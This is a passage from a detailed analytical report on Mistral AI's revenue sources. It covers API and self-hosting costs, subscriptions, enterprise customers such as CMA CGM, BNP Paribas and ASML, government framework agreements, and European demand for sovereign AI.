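| Large 4, with no licence fee | $250,000 | $0.98 | 21.3 billion |

The last row is based on a more expensive server because the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a compressed version runs on four, which might halve the cost and the break-even volume. Even then, the insurer would pay far less using the API, at $23,520 a year, than running a free model on its own hardware.

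Spheron, which rents out AI chips and so gains when companies self-host, estimated that self-hosting breaks even with paying for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 4.8 at between 16 million and 108 million tokens a day. The insurer's break-even point against Medium 3.5 is about 355 million a day. The two calculations use different assumptions, but a lower API price always makes self-hosting harder to justify on cost.

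Most of Mistral's customers host its models themselves. A few may process enough text for this to save them money, and others may have idle chips. But many must want the privacy that Mistral advertised with its first model, and the assurance that nobody else can withdraw or change the model they depend on. Mistral can then base its licence fee on what that control is worth to the customer, and doesn't have to compete with per-token prices.

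### Subscriptions to Vibe

Vibe answers questions, searches the web, writes code and carries out longer tasks. Mistral offers a free version with limits, a Pro plan at $14.99 a month before tax and a Team plan at $24.99 per user. Students can get Pro for $5.99. The Enterprise price is available only on request.

A subscriber pays the same fee each month, but Mistral's computing costs rise with use. Because a heavy user can cost more than the fee, even the paid plans have limits. Pro also comes with monthly API credits worth at least as much as the plan, so the assistant is practically free for a programmer who uses them. A cheap subscription can also lead to a larger API bill because, according to Mistral's help page *Subscription*, customers who have used up their allowance can switch on pay-as-you-go billing and pay by the token.

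Mistral would have to sell a very large number of individual subscriptions to add much to its revenue. A hundred thousand Team seats would bring in about $30 million a year at list price, or 3 per cent of the $1 billion target. Big companies presumably negotiate their own rates. Some Enterprise customers have Mistral install the assistant on their own infrastructure, which makes the arrangement closer to a software licence than to a chatbot subscription.

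### Studio, Forge and the engineers

Developers use Mistral's Studio to build, test and run agents, programs in which a model plans a task and uses tools to complete it. Mistral charges for the tokens the model uses and for each use of a tool, such as $30 for a thousand web searches or $100 for a thousand generated images. Studio is mainly a way for Mistral to sell more API use, because an agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one job and so can use far more tokens than a chatbot answering the same person.

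Forge is for organisations that want a model trained on their own material, such as engineering manuals or decades of internal code. It starts from one of Mistral's open-weight models. In *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*, Timothée Lacroix said that a small model can't be as good as a large one at everything, but customisation lets the customer choose what it should be good at. A smaller model is also cheaper to run.

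Many Forge customers train models on their own chips, so Mistral doesn't charge them for computing. It charges a licence fee for the platform, with optional fees for data preparation and for "forward-deployed scientists" who work inside the customer's organisation, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. Mistral helped one hedge fund write its own tests for a model, then trained a model to do well on them.

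The specialists also clean up data, which is often the hardest part, since few companies keep their documents in a form that a model can learn from. Mistral spends more on salaries than on computing for this work, and expanding it is slow because doubling it takes roughly twice as many skilled people. The fees stop when the project ends, so strictly they shouldn't count towards ARR. But a company that has spent a year building a model with Mistral's staff is unlikely to switch supplier soon, so the project may protect years of licence income.

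### Sales through Microsoft and other platforms

Customers can also buy Mistral's models through another company. Mistral's 2024 deal with Microsoft set the pattern for such sales. The fullest public account of the deal is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which examined whether the partnership gave Microsoft too much influence. According to the CMA, Mistral committed to keeping its flagship commercial models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for a number of years and to using some of Azure's computing. Microsoft put €15 million into bonds that could convert into shares amounting to less than 1 per cent of the company.

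Microsoft's deal with Mistral was not exclusive. By May 2024 Mistral's models were also on Amazon's Bedrock service and on Snowflake, a data platform. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, decided it had no power to review the partnership because Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral.

In a sale of this kind, the customer usually pays the platform, which runs the model on its own chips and passes part of the money to Mistral. Mistral gives up some of the price but avoids the computing cost and much of the sales work. The platform's share is unknown. The CMA removed confidential terms from its decision at the companies' request, and the published text gives no revenue share. Mistral also pays Microsoft for computing.

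How Mistral accounts for sales through cloud platforms could make a noticeable difference to its €1 billion forecast. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a Mistral model through a platform that keeps $30. Mistral receives $70 either way, but it records $100 of revenue and a $30 cost if the accounting rules treat it as the seller, and $70 of revenue if they treat the platform as the seller. Mistral has not said which treatment applies to its sales or to its ARR.

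Free licences have been a weak point in this business because a cloud company can host an Apache 2.0 model such as Large 3 and charge for access without owing Mistral anything, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Under the standard terms of the Large 4 licence, any company that sells access to the model needs an agreement with Mistral. Microsoft's Foundry service and Nvidia both offer Large 4. Mistral has in effect stopped charging big firms for using its flagship internally but kept the right to charge platforms that resell it.

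### How much does each product bring in?

Neither Mistral nor Sacra breaks down revenue by product. When Mistral announced its funding round in September 2026, it named its products and some of its customers but gave no sales figures for any of them. Mensch has said that enterprises make up about 95 per cent of the business, but an enterprise may buy a licence, API access, Vibe seats and engineers' time in a single contract, so that figure doesn't show how much each product brings in.

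Mistral probably earns more from large yearly contracts for licences, support and custom work than from metered use of its models. At list prices, it would need about 1,500 customers like the insurer, each using 2 billion tokens a month, to earn $100 million a year from Medium 3.5, and more than 4,000 if they chose Large 4. Coding agents can use much more text than that, though, and Mistral also has many small API customers that it doesn't count among its 125 large ones.

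Contracts of that kind would also help explain why Mistral's ARR seemed to run ahead of its monthly sales in autumn 2025.

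## Which companies buy from Mistral, and what are their contracts worth?

Mistral sells mostly to large European companies, especially banks, manufacturers and transport groups. Few disclose what they pay. The clearest exception is the shipping company CMA CGM, which signed a five-year, €100 million contract in April 2025.

Mistral reported having more than 100 large enterprise customers in February 2026 and more than 125 in September. It also said in September that it operated in 20 countries, though its customers may come from more or fewer.

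In May 2025, Mensch said that most of Mistral's growth was coming from Europe and "outside of the U.S." (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Europe brought in about 60 per cent of revenue in early 2026. In September, Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the customer base was becoming more geographically diverse, with growth particularly in Asia and North America. Bergqvist gave no percentages, so it's unclear whether Europe's share has fallen since February.

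The customer stories on Mistral AI's website, *Bringing customers to the frontier*, are also mostly about European organisations. About thirty of the 42 organisations are European, and roughly a third of the 42 are French. The group includes ministries, a university and several start-ups, as well as companies such as IBM and Snowflake that offer Mistral's models to their own customers, so it is not simply the biggest 42 of the 125.

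### What does the average customer pay?

Dividing February's run rate of $400 million by 100 large customers gives an average of $4 million (about €3.4 million) a year per customer. If Mistral ends 2026 with $1 billion of ARR and 125 large customers, the average will be $8 million.

The typical large customer probably pays much less than the $4 million average. The $400 million also included sales to smaller companies, API users and Vibe subscribers, who are not among the hundred. A few very big contracts can also raise the average a lot. CMA CGM's contract averages €20 million (about $23 million) a year, nearly six times the overall average. If ten customers paid that much, the other 90 would average less than $2 million, even if Mistral had no smaller customers.

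The number of employees with access doesn't reliably indicate a contract's value either. Mistral AI advertises that the insurer AXA provides secure AI tools to more than 140,000 staff. That many Vibe seats would cost about $42 million a year at the Team list price, but a contract of average size would work out to $2.40 per employee per month. AXA could be paying either amount, or a different one if it built its own assistant on Mistral's models.

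### CMA CGM's €100 million contract

Under the contract, Mistral sends staff to CMA CGM's headquarters in Marseille to find uses for AI and build models and agents for them. Six were already working there when the companies announced the deal, according to Sifted's *Mistral inks €100m deal with French shipping giant CMA CGM* (2025). Mistral had just over 200 employees at the time, so the six made up about 3 per cent of its workforce.

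CMA CGM's first projects were in customer service, such as answering claims, and in fact-checking at its media businesses, which include the news channel BFM TV. Trompiz and Loeve reported for Reuters that the shipping group's customer advisers receive a million emails a week. Rodolphe Saadé, its chief executive, expected each project to take no more than 6 to 12 months to implement but declined to set a target for the financial return.

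A year later, Mistral AI's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) listed releasing cargo and processing shipping documents among the uses. CMA CGM also has an internal assistant, MAIA, that runs on Mistral's models and can translate, summarise and answer questions about documents. According to *CMA CGM empowers its workforce with Mistral AI*, a case study by Mistral, thousands of the company's more than 155,000 employees had access. CMA CGM is clearly a paying customer with working tools, but neither account gives a measured saving, so outsiders can't judge whether it is getting good value.

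The contract was very large for Mistral when the two companies signed it. Mensch later said the run rate in early 2025 was $20 million, or about €17 million, so this one customer had agreed to pay more per year, on average, than all of Mistral's customers combined were paying then. The contract may also explain much of Mensch's claim, a month after the signing, that Mistral had tripled its "business" in 100 days. If yearly business rose from $20 million to $60 million, and Mistral included an average year of the CMA CGM contract, that contract accounted for more than half of the increase.

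By February 2026 the same €20 million a year was only about 6 per cent of Mistral's run rate.

### The banks: BNP Paribas and HSBC

BNP Paribas is one of Mistral's longest-standing customers. Its trading division began testing Mistral's models in September 2023, the month Mistral released its first one, and the bank extended the trials to other divisions from February 2024. In July 2024, BNP Paribas (2024) announced a multi-year agreement covering all of Mistral's commercial models. In May 2026, the bank renewed the agreement for three years and added software and joint research.

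Like most of Mistral's customers, BNP Paribas hosts the models itself, running them on AI chips in its own data centres. Its business units use them through an internal service that the bank designed to offer a choice of models, including open-source ones. This setup makes it fairly easy for the bank to move work to another supplier's model.

Some of the tools are well past the pilot stage. One is HelloïZ, the virtual assistant at BNP Paribas's online bank, Hello bank! (BNP Paribas, 2026). More than a million clients have had access to the latest version since January 2026. It interprets their requests and sends them to the right place, including to human advisers. Employees also use several tools to search internal documents and analyse financial information. Other tools were still in pilots or experiments in May, and the bank expected to introduce a general assistant for employees during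 2026. It wrote that the main benefits were time saved and more reliable answers, but it published no figures for either and did not give a contract value.

In December 2025, HSBC announced a multi-year agreement to use Mistral's current and future commercial models, which it also planned to host on its own systems. HSBC wanted to use them in an existing productivity platform for staff, for translation, and for analysing the long documents behind loans. It planned to use them later for fraud checks and customer onboarding. The announcement described plans, so it is weaker evidence of use than BNP Paribas's renewal. HSBC also wrote that it was continually assessing a wide range of language models, so Mistral can't count on being its only supplier.

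### The manufacturers: ASML, BMW and Airbus

In September 2025 the chip-equipment maker ASML announced an agreement to "explore" the use of Mistral's models in its products, research and operations, together with a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral (ASML, 2025). According to Mistral AI's *ASML accelerates advanced semiconductor lithography with Mistral* (2026), the first projects included analysis of machine logs, automatic writing of technical documentation, and agents that look for software faults.

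One of these projects has produced the only measured result among the six customers described here. ASML (2026) reported that in early pilots, AI diagnosed certain faults in its machines more than 70 per cent faster than before and as accurately as engineers. Faster repairs are valuable because a chip factory loses production whenever one of these machines is down. But ASML did not publish how many cases it tested.

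ASML has also worked with Mistral on software that adjusts a chip's design so that the pattern prints correctly. ASML completed an early validation with one of its own customers in January 2026. If ASML sells this as a product, Mistral could earn money from chipmakers indirectly. Futurum Group's *Is an ASML-Mistral Alliance the Blueprint for European AI?* pointed out that ASML's challenges have more to do with physics than with customer-service chatbots. That is a fair reason to doubt the design software, but it applies less to diagnosing faults, which depends heavily on error logs and service records.

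BMW's project is at an earlier stage. The carmaker runs thousands of virtual crash tests a week and wants to use the results, more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) so far, to train specialised models with Mistral. In *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, Fischer called the collaboration a "first step" and gave no price or result. Much of Mistral's early income from the project may come from building the models, and it would have to sell BMW a continuing licence or further projects to sustain that income.

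Airbus has made a firmer commitment. Airbus (2026) announced on 28 May that it would acquire licences for Mistral's full range of products and run the models on its own premises, in trusted clouds or wherever else suited it and its customers. It also gets access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over what the company develops next. Airbus listed uses ranging from technical documents for aircraft to a coding assistant for military work, but called them "potential areas", and work had begun on only some of them. Object recognition on board aircraft and spacecraft was still to be explored.

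BMW, Airbus and the power company EDF featured at a Mistral event in Paris that day. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* noted that none of the three agreements had a published amount or a deployment timetable.

| Customer | Latest agreement | Where the models run | Published value | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA CGM | April 2025, five years | Not published | €100 million | Assistant available to thousands of staff |
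| ASML | September 2025, long-term | Not published | None | Mostly pilots |
| HSBC | December 2025, multi-year | The bank's own systems | None | Announced plans |
| BNP Paribas | May 2026, three-year renewal | The bank's own data centres | None | Several tools in use, others in pilots |
| BMW | May 2026 | Not published | None | Early development |
| Airbus | May 2026 | Own premises and trusted clouds | None | Licences agreed, some projects begun |

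ASML may be paying more for its trials than another company pays for an assistant for its whole staff. But a customer can easily end a pilot, whereas it would have to replace a tool that employees or clients use every day. Mistral's income from BNP Paribas and CMA CGM therefore looks safer than its income from BMW, whatever the amounts.

### When customers are also shareholders

Three of these six customers, CMA CGM, BNP Paribas and ASML, also own shares in Mistral. The Belgian bank Belfius, another customer, does too. Luxembourg, whose government appears in Mistral's customer stories, invested in September 2026.

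Sales to its own investors could inflate Mistral's revenue. Suppose a company buys €100 million of new Mistral shares and then signs a five-year contract for €100 million of AI services. After five years Mistral has received €200 million, but half of it was investment. This is fine if the company needed the services, but if it bought them mainly to support its investment, Mistral's revenue would overstate what an unconnected company would pay.

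A large shareholder could have a strong incentive to spend more with Mistral. Mistral's valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025 was 39 times its reported ARR of €300 million. If later investors applied the same multiple, an extra €1 million a year of spending by ASML would add €39 million to Mistral's value and about €4.3 million to the value of ASML's stake, which is 11.1 per cent once all share options are counted. At that multiple, any shareholder with more than about 2.6 per cent would gain more on paper than it spent in a year.

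The gain would disappear if investors noticed and put a lower value on those sales. There is no public evidence that ASML or anyone else has bought services for this reason. By the same calculation, small shareholders have much less reason to try it.

Mistral's customers have good reasons to buy apart from any investment in the company. BNP Paribas invested in the December 2023 funding round, but it was already testing Mistral's models three months earlier. It ran further trials in the first half of 2024 before signing a contract. Like an ordinary customer, the bank also uses other suppliers' models, and it describes Mistral as its choice for "selected use cases".

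CMA CGM's deal with Mistral looks less generous next to the one it signed with Google in July 2024. Trompiz and Loeve put the Google deal at $150 million over five years, about €137 million at the exchange rate they used. The two contracts cover different work, so their prices can't be compared directly. Still, a company that wanted to inflate Mistral's sales as much as possible would hardly have given Google a larger contract.

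In an interview with the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, translated in Hacker News' *ASML CEO*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company chose Mistral because it needed a partner willing to adapt its models without ASML's or its customers' data leaving ASML. He added that this was Mistral's business model anyway. Fouquet had a large investment to defend, but his reason is specific and is consistent with BNP Paribas and HSBC's decisions to run Mistral's models on their own systems.

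ASML's accounts don't show what any contract with Mistral is worth. For 2025, ASML (2025) did report €4.4 billion of purchases from the lens maker Carl Zeiss SMT, in which it owns 24.9 per cent. Accounting rules require companies to disclose significant dealings with associates, which are businesses they can influence strongly but don't control. ASML classes Carl Zeiss SMT as an associate but Mistral as an ordinary equity investment. A Mistral contract would also be tiny next to ASML's sales of €32.7 billion, and its auditor set the threshold for a material error at €607 million.

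Mistral could largely answer the concern by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from shareholders. Comparing what ASML and Airbus pay for similar licences and support would also help, as would knowing whether any investment agreement required the investor to buy services. Usage data would help too, because a customer that bought mainly to protect its shares would probably leave much of what it paid for unused. The strongest evidence of real demand would be a shareholder selling its stake and then renewing its contract on similar terms. Some of this might come out if Mistral listed its shares, since companies normally have to describe their dealings with major shareholders in a prospectus.

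Until then, the concern applies more to Mistral's growth in 2025 than to its present size. CMA CGM's contract could have roughly doubled the run rate of early 2025, and a similar contract from another investor would have changed the growth figures again. Mistral would need more than forty such contracts to reach $1 billion of ARR. Companies with no known stake in Mistral, such as Airbus and BMW, have also signed up.

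Two customers, BNP Paribas and HSBC, were among the banks that lent Mistral about $830 million for a data centre near Paris, according to Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral. Lenders want a borrower to have steady revenue, but they gain less than shareholders from fast growth. Nvidia is a shareholder, sells Mistral its chips and will use some of the data centre's computing capacity.

### How dependent is Mistral on a few customers?

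Mistral has not published how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers. Of the six contracts, CMA CGM's is the only one outsiders can measure. It was about 6 per cent of the February run rate, which made it important, but losing it would not have endangered Mistral. By the time Mistral reaches $1 billion, the contract would make up a little over 2 per cent.

Microsoft may well become Mistral's largest customer by a wide margin. In July 2026 it agreed to use Mistral's computing capacity in Europe, in what Constellation Research reported as a "multibillion dollar commitment". Even $2 billion spread over five years would average $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's entire revenue run rate in February. Mistral can earn that money only as it builds the capacity. If Microsoft does become its largest customer, dozens of new enterprise contracts would do little to reduce the risk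 of depending on one buyer.

There is also very little evidence on renewals, mainly because most of the contracts are new. CMA CGM's runs until 2030 and EDF's until 2031. BNP Paribas renewed and widened its agreement less than two years after its first groupwide contract. This is the best public sign that a large customer was satisfied, but it is less reassuring because the bank is also a shareholder. Investors usually ask how much last year's customers are spending this year, after subtracting those who left, but Mistral doesn't publish that figure.

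Consultancies make the customer figures harder to interpret. Accenture is a global delivery partner for Mistral, according to European Business Magazine, and Constellation Research's *Mistral said it raised €3 billion in Series D funding* said the two had recently expanded their partnership. A consultancy can introduce Mistral to companies its own sales staff would take years to reach, and supply engineers to install the models. In return, the consultancy keeps part of what the customer spends.

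The French public investment group Caisse des Dépôts has a framework agreement worth up to €140 million for a project built around Mistral's products. The IT companies Sopra Steria and Computacenter hold the contract, so Caisse des Dépôts pays them, and Mistral receives only whatever share it has agreed with them.

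## What do governments and public bodies buy from Mistral?

Governments and public bodies account for about a fifth of Mistral's software revenue, and French public bodies alone for a tenth. Mensch gave both figures on 12 May 2026 to a French parliamentary inquiry into dependence on foreign digital technology. He was under oath but speaking from memory ("de tête"), according to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

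Public bodies buy much the same things as companies, mainly models, assistants for staff and help installing them. Their known orders are much smaller than the political announcements suggest. The French civil service has run a trial with 10,000 licences, and Germany has signed nothing that obliges it to buy.

### Why a framework agreement isn't revenue

Many of these deals are framework agreements or plans to sign one. A framework agreement is a public contract that sets the terms on which many bodies may later place orders, without guaranteeing how much they will order.

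The public buyer normally holds a competition and chooses one or more suppliers. The framework agreement then sets prices and conditions for a few years, often with a ceiling on total spending. The ministries or agencies it covers can place orders without repeating the full process, though if there are several suppliers, they may have to compete again for each order. Buyers commit to paying only when they place an order, and the supplier recognises revenue as it delivers.

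Suppose a ministry signs a three-year framework with a ceiling of €60 million, and its departments order €2 million of services in the first year, €5 million in the second and €8 million in the third. The supplier earns €15 million, a quarter of the ceiling, and only €2 million of it in the year of the announcement. It shouldn't count the unordered €45 million in its ARR, because nobody has promised to spend it. Mistral likewise shouldn't count unordered spending under Caisse des Dépôts' framework of "up to €140 million", and Sopra Steria and Computacenter take a share of what is ordered.

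Published values can also be meaningless. One notice from the Publications Office of the EU, for a framework in Kiel unrelated to Mistral, gives a final value of €1, which is presumably a placeholder.

| Buyer | Date | What it covers | Scale | Published value | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French armed forces ministry | December 2025 | Models, software and services | All the forces and several affiliated bodies | None | Framework runs to about December 2028 |
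| French civil service | December 2025 | Trial of an assistant | 10,000 licences | One ministry's share, at most €129,849 | Trial ended in June |
| French universities | Early 2026 | Trial of API access and a chatbot | 72 institutions by February | None | Trial year, with a European tender planned |
| France Travail | February 2025 | Models for two staff tools | 55,000 advisers | None | Customer as of May |
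| France and Germany, with SAP | November 2025 | Planned software and agents for administration | Not settled | None | Germany has no binding agreement |
| Luxembourg | June 2025 | Use in central government | Not published | None | Framework contracts, and a shareholder since September |
| European Space Agency | September 2026 | Letter of intent on AI for space | Not settled | None | Exploring uses |

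### The French armed forces

The broadest agreement is with France's armed forces ministry. The ministry notified Mistral of the three-year framework on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service can also use it, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

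AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the framework. It coordinates all the ministry's AI projects and also builds and deploys systems itself, according to AASSDN's *Innovation AMIAD une agence clé pour l’IA de défense*. A customer with that much expertise may mainly want models and support and need less of the project work that Mistral does for companies.

Before the framework, AMIAD had already signed a cooperation protocol with Mistral in March 2025, which the Ministère des Armées announced at the time. The two also do research together on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

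At the inquiry, a member of parliament raised Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models and asked about Mistral's ethical limits. Mensch replied that Mistral advises the ministry on how reliable its tools are but claims no say in how the armed forces use them. He argued that the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. This position probably makes Mistral an easier supplier for a defence ministry to choose.

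### The French civil service trial

The trial sounds much bigger in Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), which describes a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants, with the goal of eventually making the company's assistant available to all 5.7 million public servants in France.

At the list price for Vibe's Team plan, 10,000 seats would cost about $3 million a year, or less than 1 per cent of Mistral's run rate in February. Seats for all 5.7 million would cost $1.7 billion a year, far more than Mistral's revenue target. No government would pay list price for that many seats. But DINUM, the central digital department that ran the trial, has a total budget of only about €55 million, according to an earlier hearing of the same inquiry at the Assemblée nationale. A national rollout would have to be funded from elsewhere.

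The only published sum is a small one, a contribution of at most €129,849.19 from the economy ministry under the *Convention de délégation de gestion* (Ministère de l'économie, 2025). Other ministries may have paid too, and some of the money may have gone to other suppliers. DINUM offered staff an assistant that used one of Mistral's commercial models, running on dedicated machines at the French cloud company Outscale.

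The government's evaluation, DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), was fairly positive. In the economy and justice ministries, 75 per cent of the testers who replied found the assistant useful for their job and 65 per cent would recommend it to a colleague. Although 57 per cent thought other generative AI tools met their needs better, 56 per cent were using tools such as ChatGPT less often at work.

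DITP, the department for public-sector reform, also timed about thirty volunteers with and without the assistant. With it, they summarised a six-page document in 28 minutes instead of 33 and answered a chain of emails in 19 minutes instead of 21. Independent markers gave the AI-assisted work slightly higher grades. DITP warned against applying these results to the whole civil service. The surveys call for similar caution because replies from the economy ministries fell from 1,359 in December to 465 in June, and people who had stopped using the assistant may well have been less likely to answer.

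The economy ministry wanted the trial to guide purchases from mid-2026. No larger purchase appears to have followed by early December. Mensch told the inquiry in May that Mistral was working in Luxembourg's central government, but "not at all" on a similar scale in France's.

Three French government inspectorates (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026) found that ministries were still separately developing general tools for tasks such as translation and summarising, and that national management did little to encourage sharing. Mistral may therefore have to win over ministries one at a time, and some already have their own assistant.

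### Universities and the jobs agency

French universities are running a similar trial through Amue, an agency that provides them with shared services. By 9 February, 72 institutions had reserved 515 of the 540 available shares, according to Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026). Each share allows 150,000 tokens a day for 300 days, so all 540 allow 24.3 billion tokens. At the $2.70 per million tokens that the insurer in the earlier example would pay for Medium 3.5, that many tokens would cost about $66,000 through the API. The universities use an older model on dedicated machines and also get a chatbot, so their actual bill will differ, but the contract is unlikely to be large.

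The next stage could be worth much more, and Mistral might not win it. Amue plans a framework agreement for "sovereign" generative AI. It will hold a European call for tenders because the expected value is above the legal threshold. In February it had not decided whether to choose one supplier or several. Each interested university would place its own order. Staff already know Mistral's models, which gives the company an advantage, but the lessons of the trial will also help Amue write a specification that rivals can bid for.

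France Travail, the public employment agency, has gone further than either trial. Davies (2025) reported for Euronews in February that it would use Mistral's models in ChatFT, a writing assistant, and MatchFT, which helps advisers match jobseekers with jobs. ChatFT has been available to all 55,000 advisers since the end of 2024, according to Sopra Steria's *France Travail makes AI a new accelerator*. Staff also use Mistral's models to summarise jobseekers' histories and look up the rules on benefits, according to Mistral AI's *France Travail empowers job seekers with AI* (2026).

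The same number of Team seats would cost $16.5 million a year. France Travail probably pays much less, because it has its own tools and needs only the models behind them.

### What happened to the Franco-German plan?

In November 2025 France and Germany announced plans for a partnership with Mistral and SAP, the German business software company. They wanted AI in the software that administrations use to manage money and resources, automatic invoice checks, and agents to help officials and citizens. According to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), the joint press release on the German digital ministry's website, the four parties would sign a binding framework agreement on scope and financing by mid-2026, and administrations would introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030.

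No agreement had been signed by mid-2026. On 9 October the newspaper *Welt* reported that the German government had left the project. A government spokesperson said that it had no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the work on their own, according to a Chinese account of the German coverage, 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026). *Welt* also pointed to new competition from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, which had merged with Canada's Cohere and was offering sovereign AI with it to the German public sector.

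The digital ministry then denied that it had withdrawn and said cooperation was continuing unchanged, as heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026) reported on 14 October.

These accounts can be reconciled. On 3 December, the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) summarised the government's answer to a parliamentary question, which was that Germany had signed only a letter of intent to explore closer cooperation and no binding framework. Such talks can continue "unchanged" for years without an order. The spokesperson's statement that Germany had no plans to buy matters more for Mistral's 2026 revenue than whether Germany had formally withdrawn. Mistral can still sell through SAP, which said its cooperation with Mistral was unaffected.

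### Luxembourg and other governments

Luxembourg signed a strategic partnership with Mistral in June 2025. Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack* describes it as part of a national AI programme rather than a one-off pilot. Mensch told the French inquiry that Mistral had "significant" framework contracts in Luxembourg. The country has fewer than 700,000 inhabitants, so even a contract for its whole central government would cover far fewer people than a similar one in France.

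The European Space Agency signed a letter of intent with Mistral on 16 September 2026. The agency already has Orbit, a secure assistant for engineers that came from earlier work involving Mistral. ESA (2026) listed Earth observation and engineering among the areas to explore but announced no purchase.

Press reports also list Greece and Estonia as government customers of Mistral, though it's unclear what they have bought or at what price. Mensch said that Mistral works on defence with allies of France, subject to export controls, but didn't name them. Mistral also collaborates with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, but that doesn't necessarily mean it sells to the Saudi government.

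### How much of Mistral's revenue is public money?

Mensch's 20 per cent is the only direct figure for public bodies' share of revenue, and it covers software but not computing capacity. If all of February's $400 million run rate had come from software, public bodies would have been paying about $80 million (€69 million) a year, half of it from France. The same share of $1 billion would be $200 million. Mensch didn't say whether he included what public bodies buy through companies like Sopra Steria. The 95 per cent "enterprise" share he gave in January must have included public bodies, if both figures are right.

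He also told the inquiry that France brought in about 30 per cent of total revenue and Europe 75 per cent. If software sales are split the same way, public bodies account for around a third of Mistral's revenue in France and a seventh elsewhere. Losing every French public customer would then cut its software sales by about a tenth.

### States that buy and invest

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has backed Mistral since its first funding round in 2023. The French state and Caisse des Dépôts jointly own Bpifrance, so both can gain from a rise in Mistral's value while also buying its products. Caisse des Dépôts has also committed to buying computing capacity.

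A state has less reason than a company to buy services to support the value of its stake in the supplier. Any paper gain would be tiny next to a national budget, and the officials who choose software don't manage the investment. A more plausible worry is that a government buys from a national AI company because it wants the company to succeed, whether or not it owns any shares. Luxembourg signed its partnership more than a year before it invested, so it had no stake to protect when it signed.

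Revenue that depends on industrial policy counts towards Mistral's €1 billion forecast for 2026, but a change of government can end that revenue, and France elects a new president in spring 2027.

### Do politicians steer contracts to Mistral?

French leaders have promoted the company. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. France and Germany named Mistral and SAP as partners while the scope and financing of their plan were still open, and a competitor could fairly ask how the governments had chosen the two companies. David Amiel, then France's minister for the civil service, said in the joint release that the partnership was a chance to promote European AI "through public procurement". The governments say that Europe needs suppliers it controls and that the partnership was open to other European companies.

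The best-known controversy concerns Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, who became an adviser to Mistral and one of its early shareholders. In 2023 he argued publicly for lighter European rules on models like Mistral's, and France took a similar line in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the former minister stood to gain from the outcome. The French ethics authority had limited his contacts with former colleagues in government, and O maintained that he had respected those limits.

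The episode is a reasonable cause for concern about access and lobbying, but it provides little evidence about government contracts. O left office almost a year before Mistral existed, so he can't have awarded the company any contracts as a minister.

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral wasn't trying to raise by much the share of its revenue that comes from the public sector, and that Europe had to keep competition very strong. In the same hearing, though, he called for public spending on digital services to start with AI and be concentrated there. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, supported a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing, while admitting it was an imperfect tool. Mistral would benefit from both proposals.

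So far, political support has brought Mistral more publicity than money. The French civil service is still running a trial, and Germany has not signed the framework it announced, which suggests that ministers cannot simply direct contracts to the company. The armed forces' agreement is harder to judge without knowing how many companies competed for it and how much the forces have ordered since.

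## How much of the demand comes from Europe's wish for independence from American technology?

The wish for independence from American technology probably accounts for a substantial minority of the demand. Nobody has measured the share, and Mistral has an interest in making it sound large. Many European buyers, especially governments, worry about depending on American suppliers. But companies mostly say they chose Mistral to keep their data private and adapt models to their own work, and an American supplier could offer both.

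One way to separate the two motives is to imagine an American company offering the same downloadable models, engineers and prices. A defence ministry would very likely still choose Mistral, while a bank that only wants to keep client files on its own servers might not care which company it used.

### What do buyers mean by "sovereign AI"?

Sovereign AI is AI whose data, models and computing stay under the control of the buyer or the buyer's country. Buyers who ask for it may care about where their data is stored, which country's laws apply to it, who can switch the service off, or who controls the model.

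Keeping data in Europe is the easiest part of independence to arrange. American cloud companies have run data centres in Europe for years, so a French bank can keep its files near Paris and still buy from Microsoft.

American law can still apply to data stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" if American investigators have a valid warrant, even if the server is abroad. The act settled a long dispute in which Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Providers can challenge an order in court, and the act doesn't allow officials to search foreign data at will. But when French senators asked Microsoft France's legal director in June 2025 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities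 without France's agreement, he said he could not, though he added that this had never happened.

Encryption helps less with AI than with ordinary storage. A bank can encrypt an archive and keep the key, but a model normally needs the unencrypted text to summarise a document.

A separate worry is that a government can block access to a service without ever asking for data. Control of the model matters even when relations are good, because a supplier that runs it on its own servers can change or retire it, and a system that the customer spent months testing may start to behave differently.

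| What the buyer wants to know | American model through an API | Mistral's API in Europe | Mistral's open-weight model on the buyer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the data? | Often in Europe, if the buyer asks | In Europe | On the buyer's premises |
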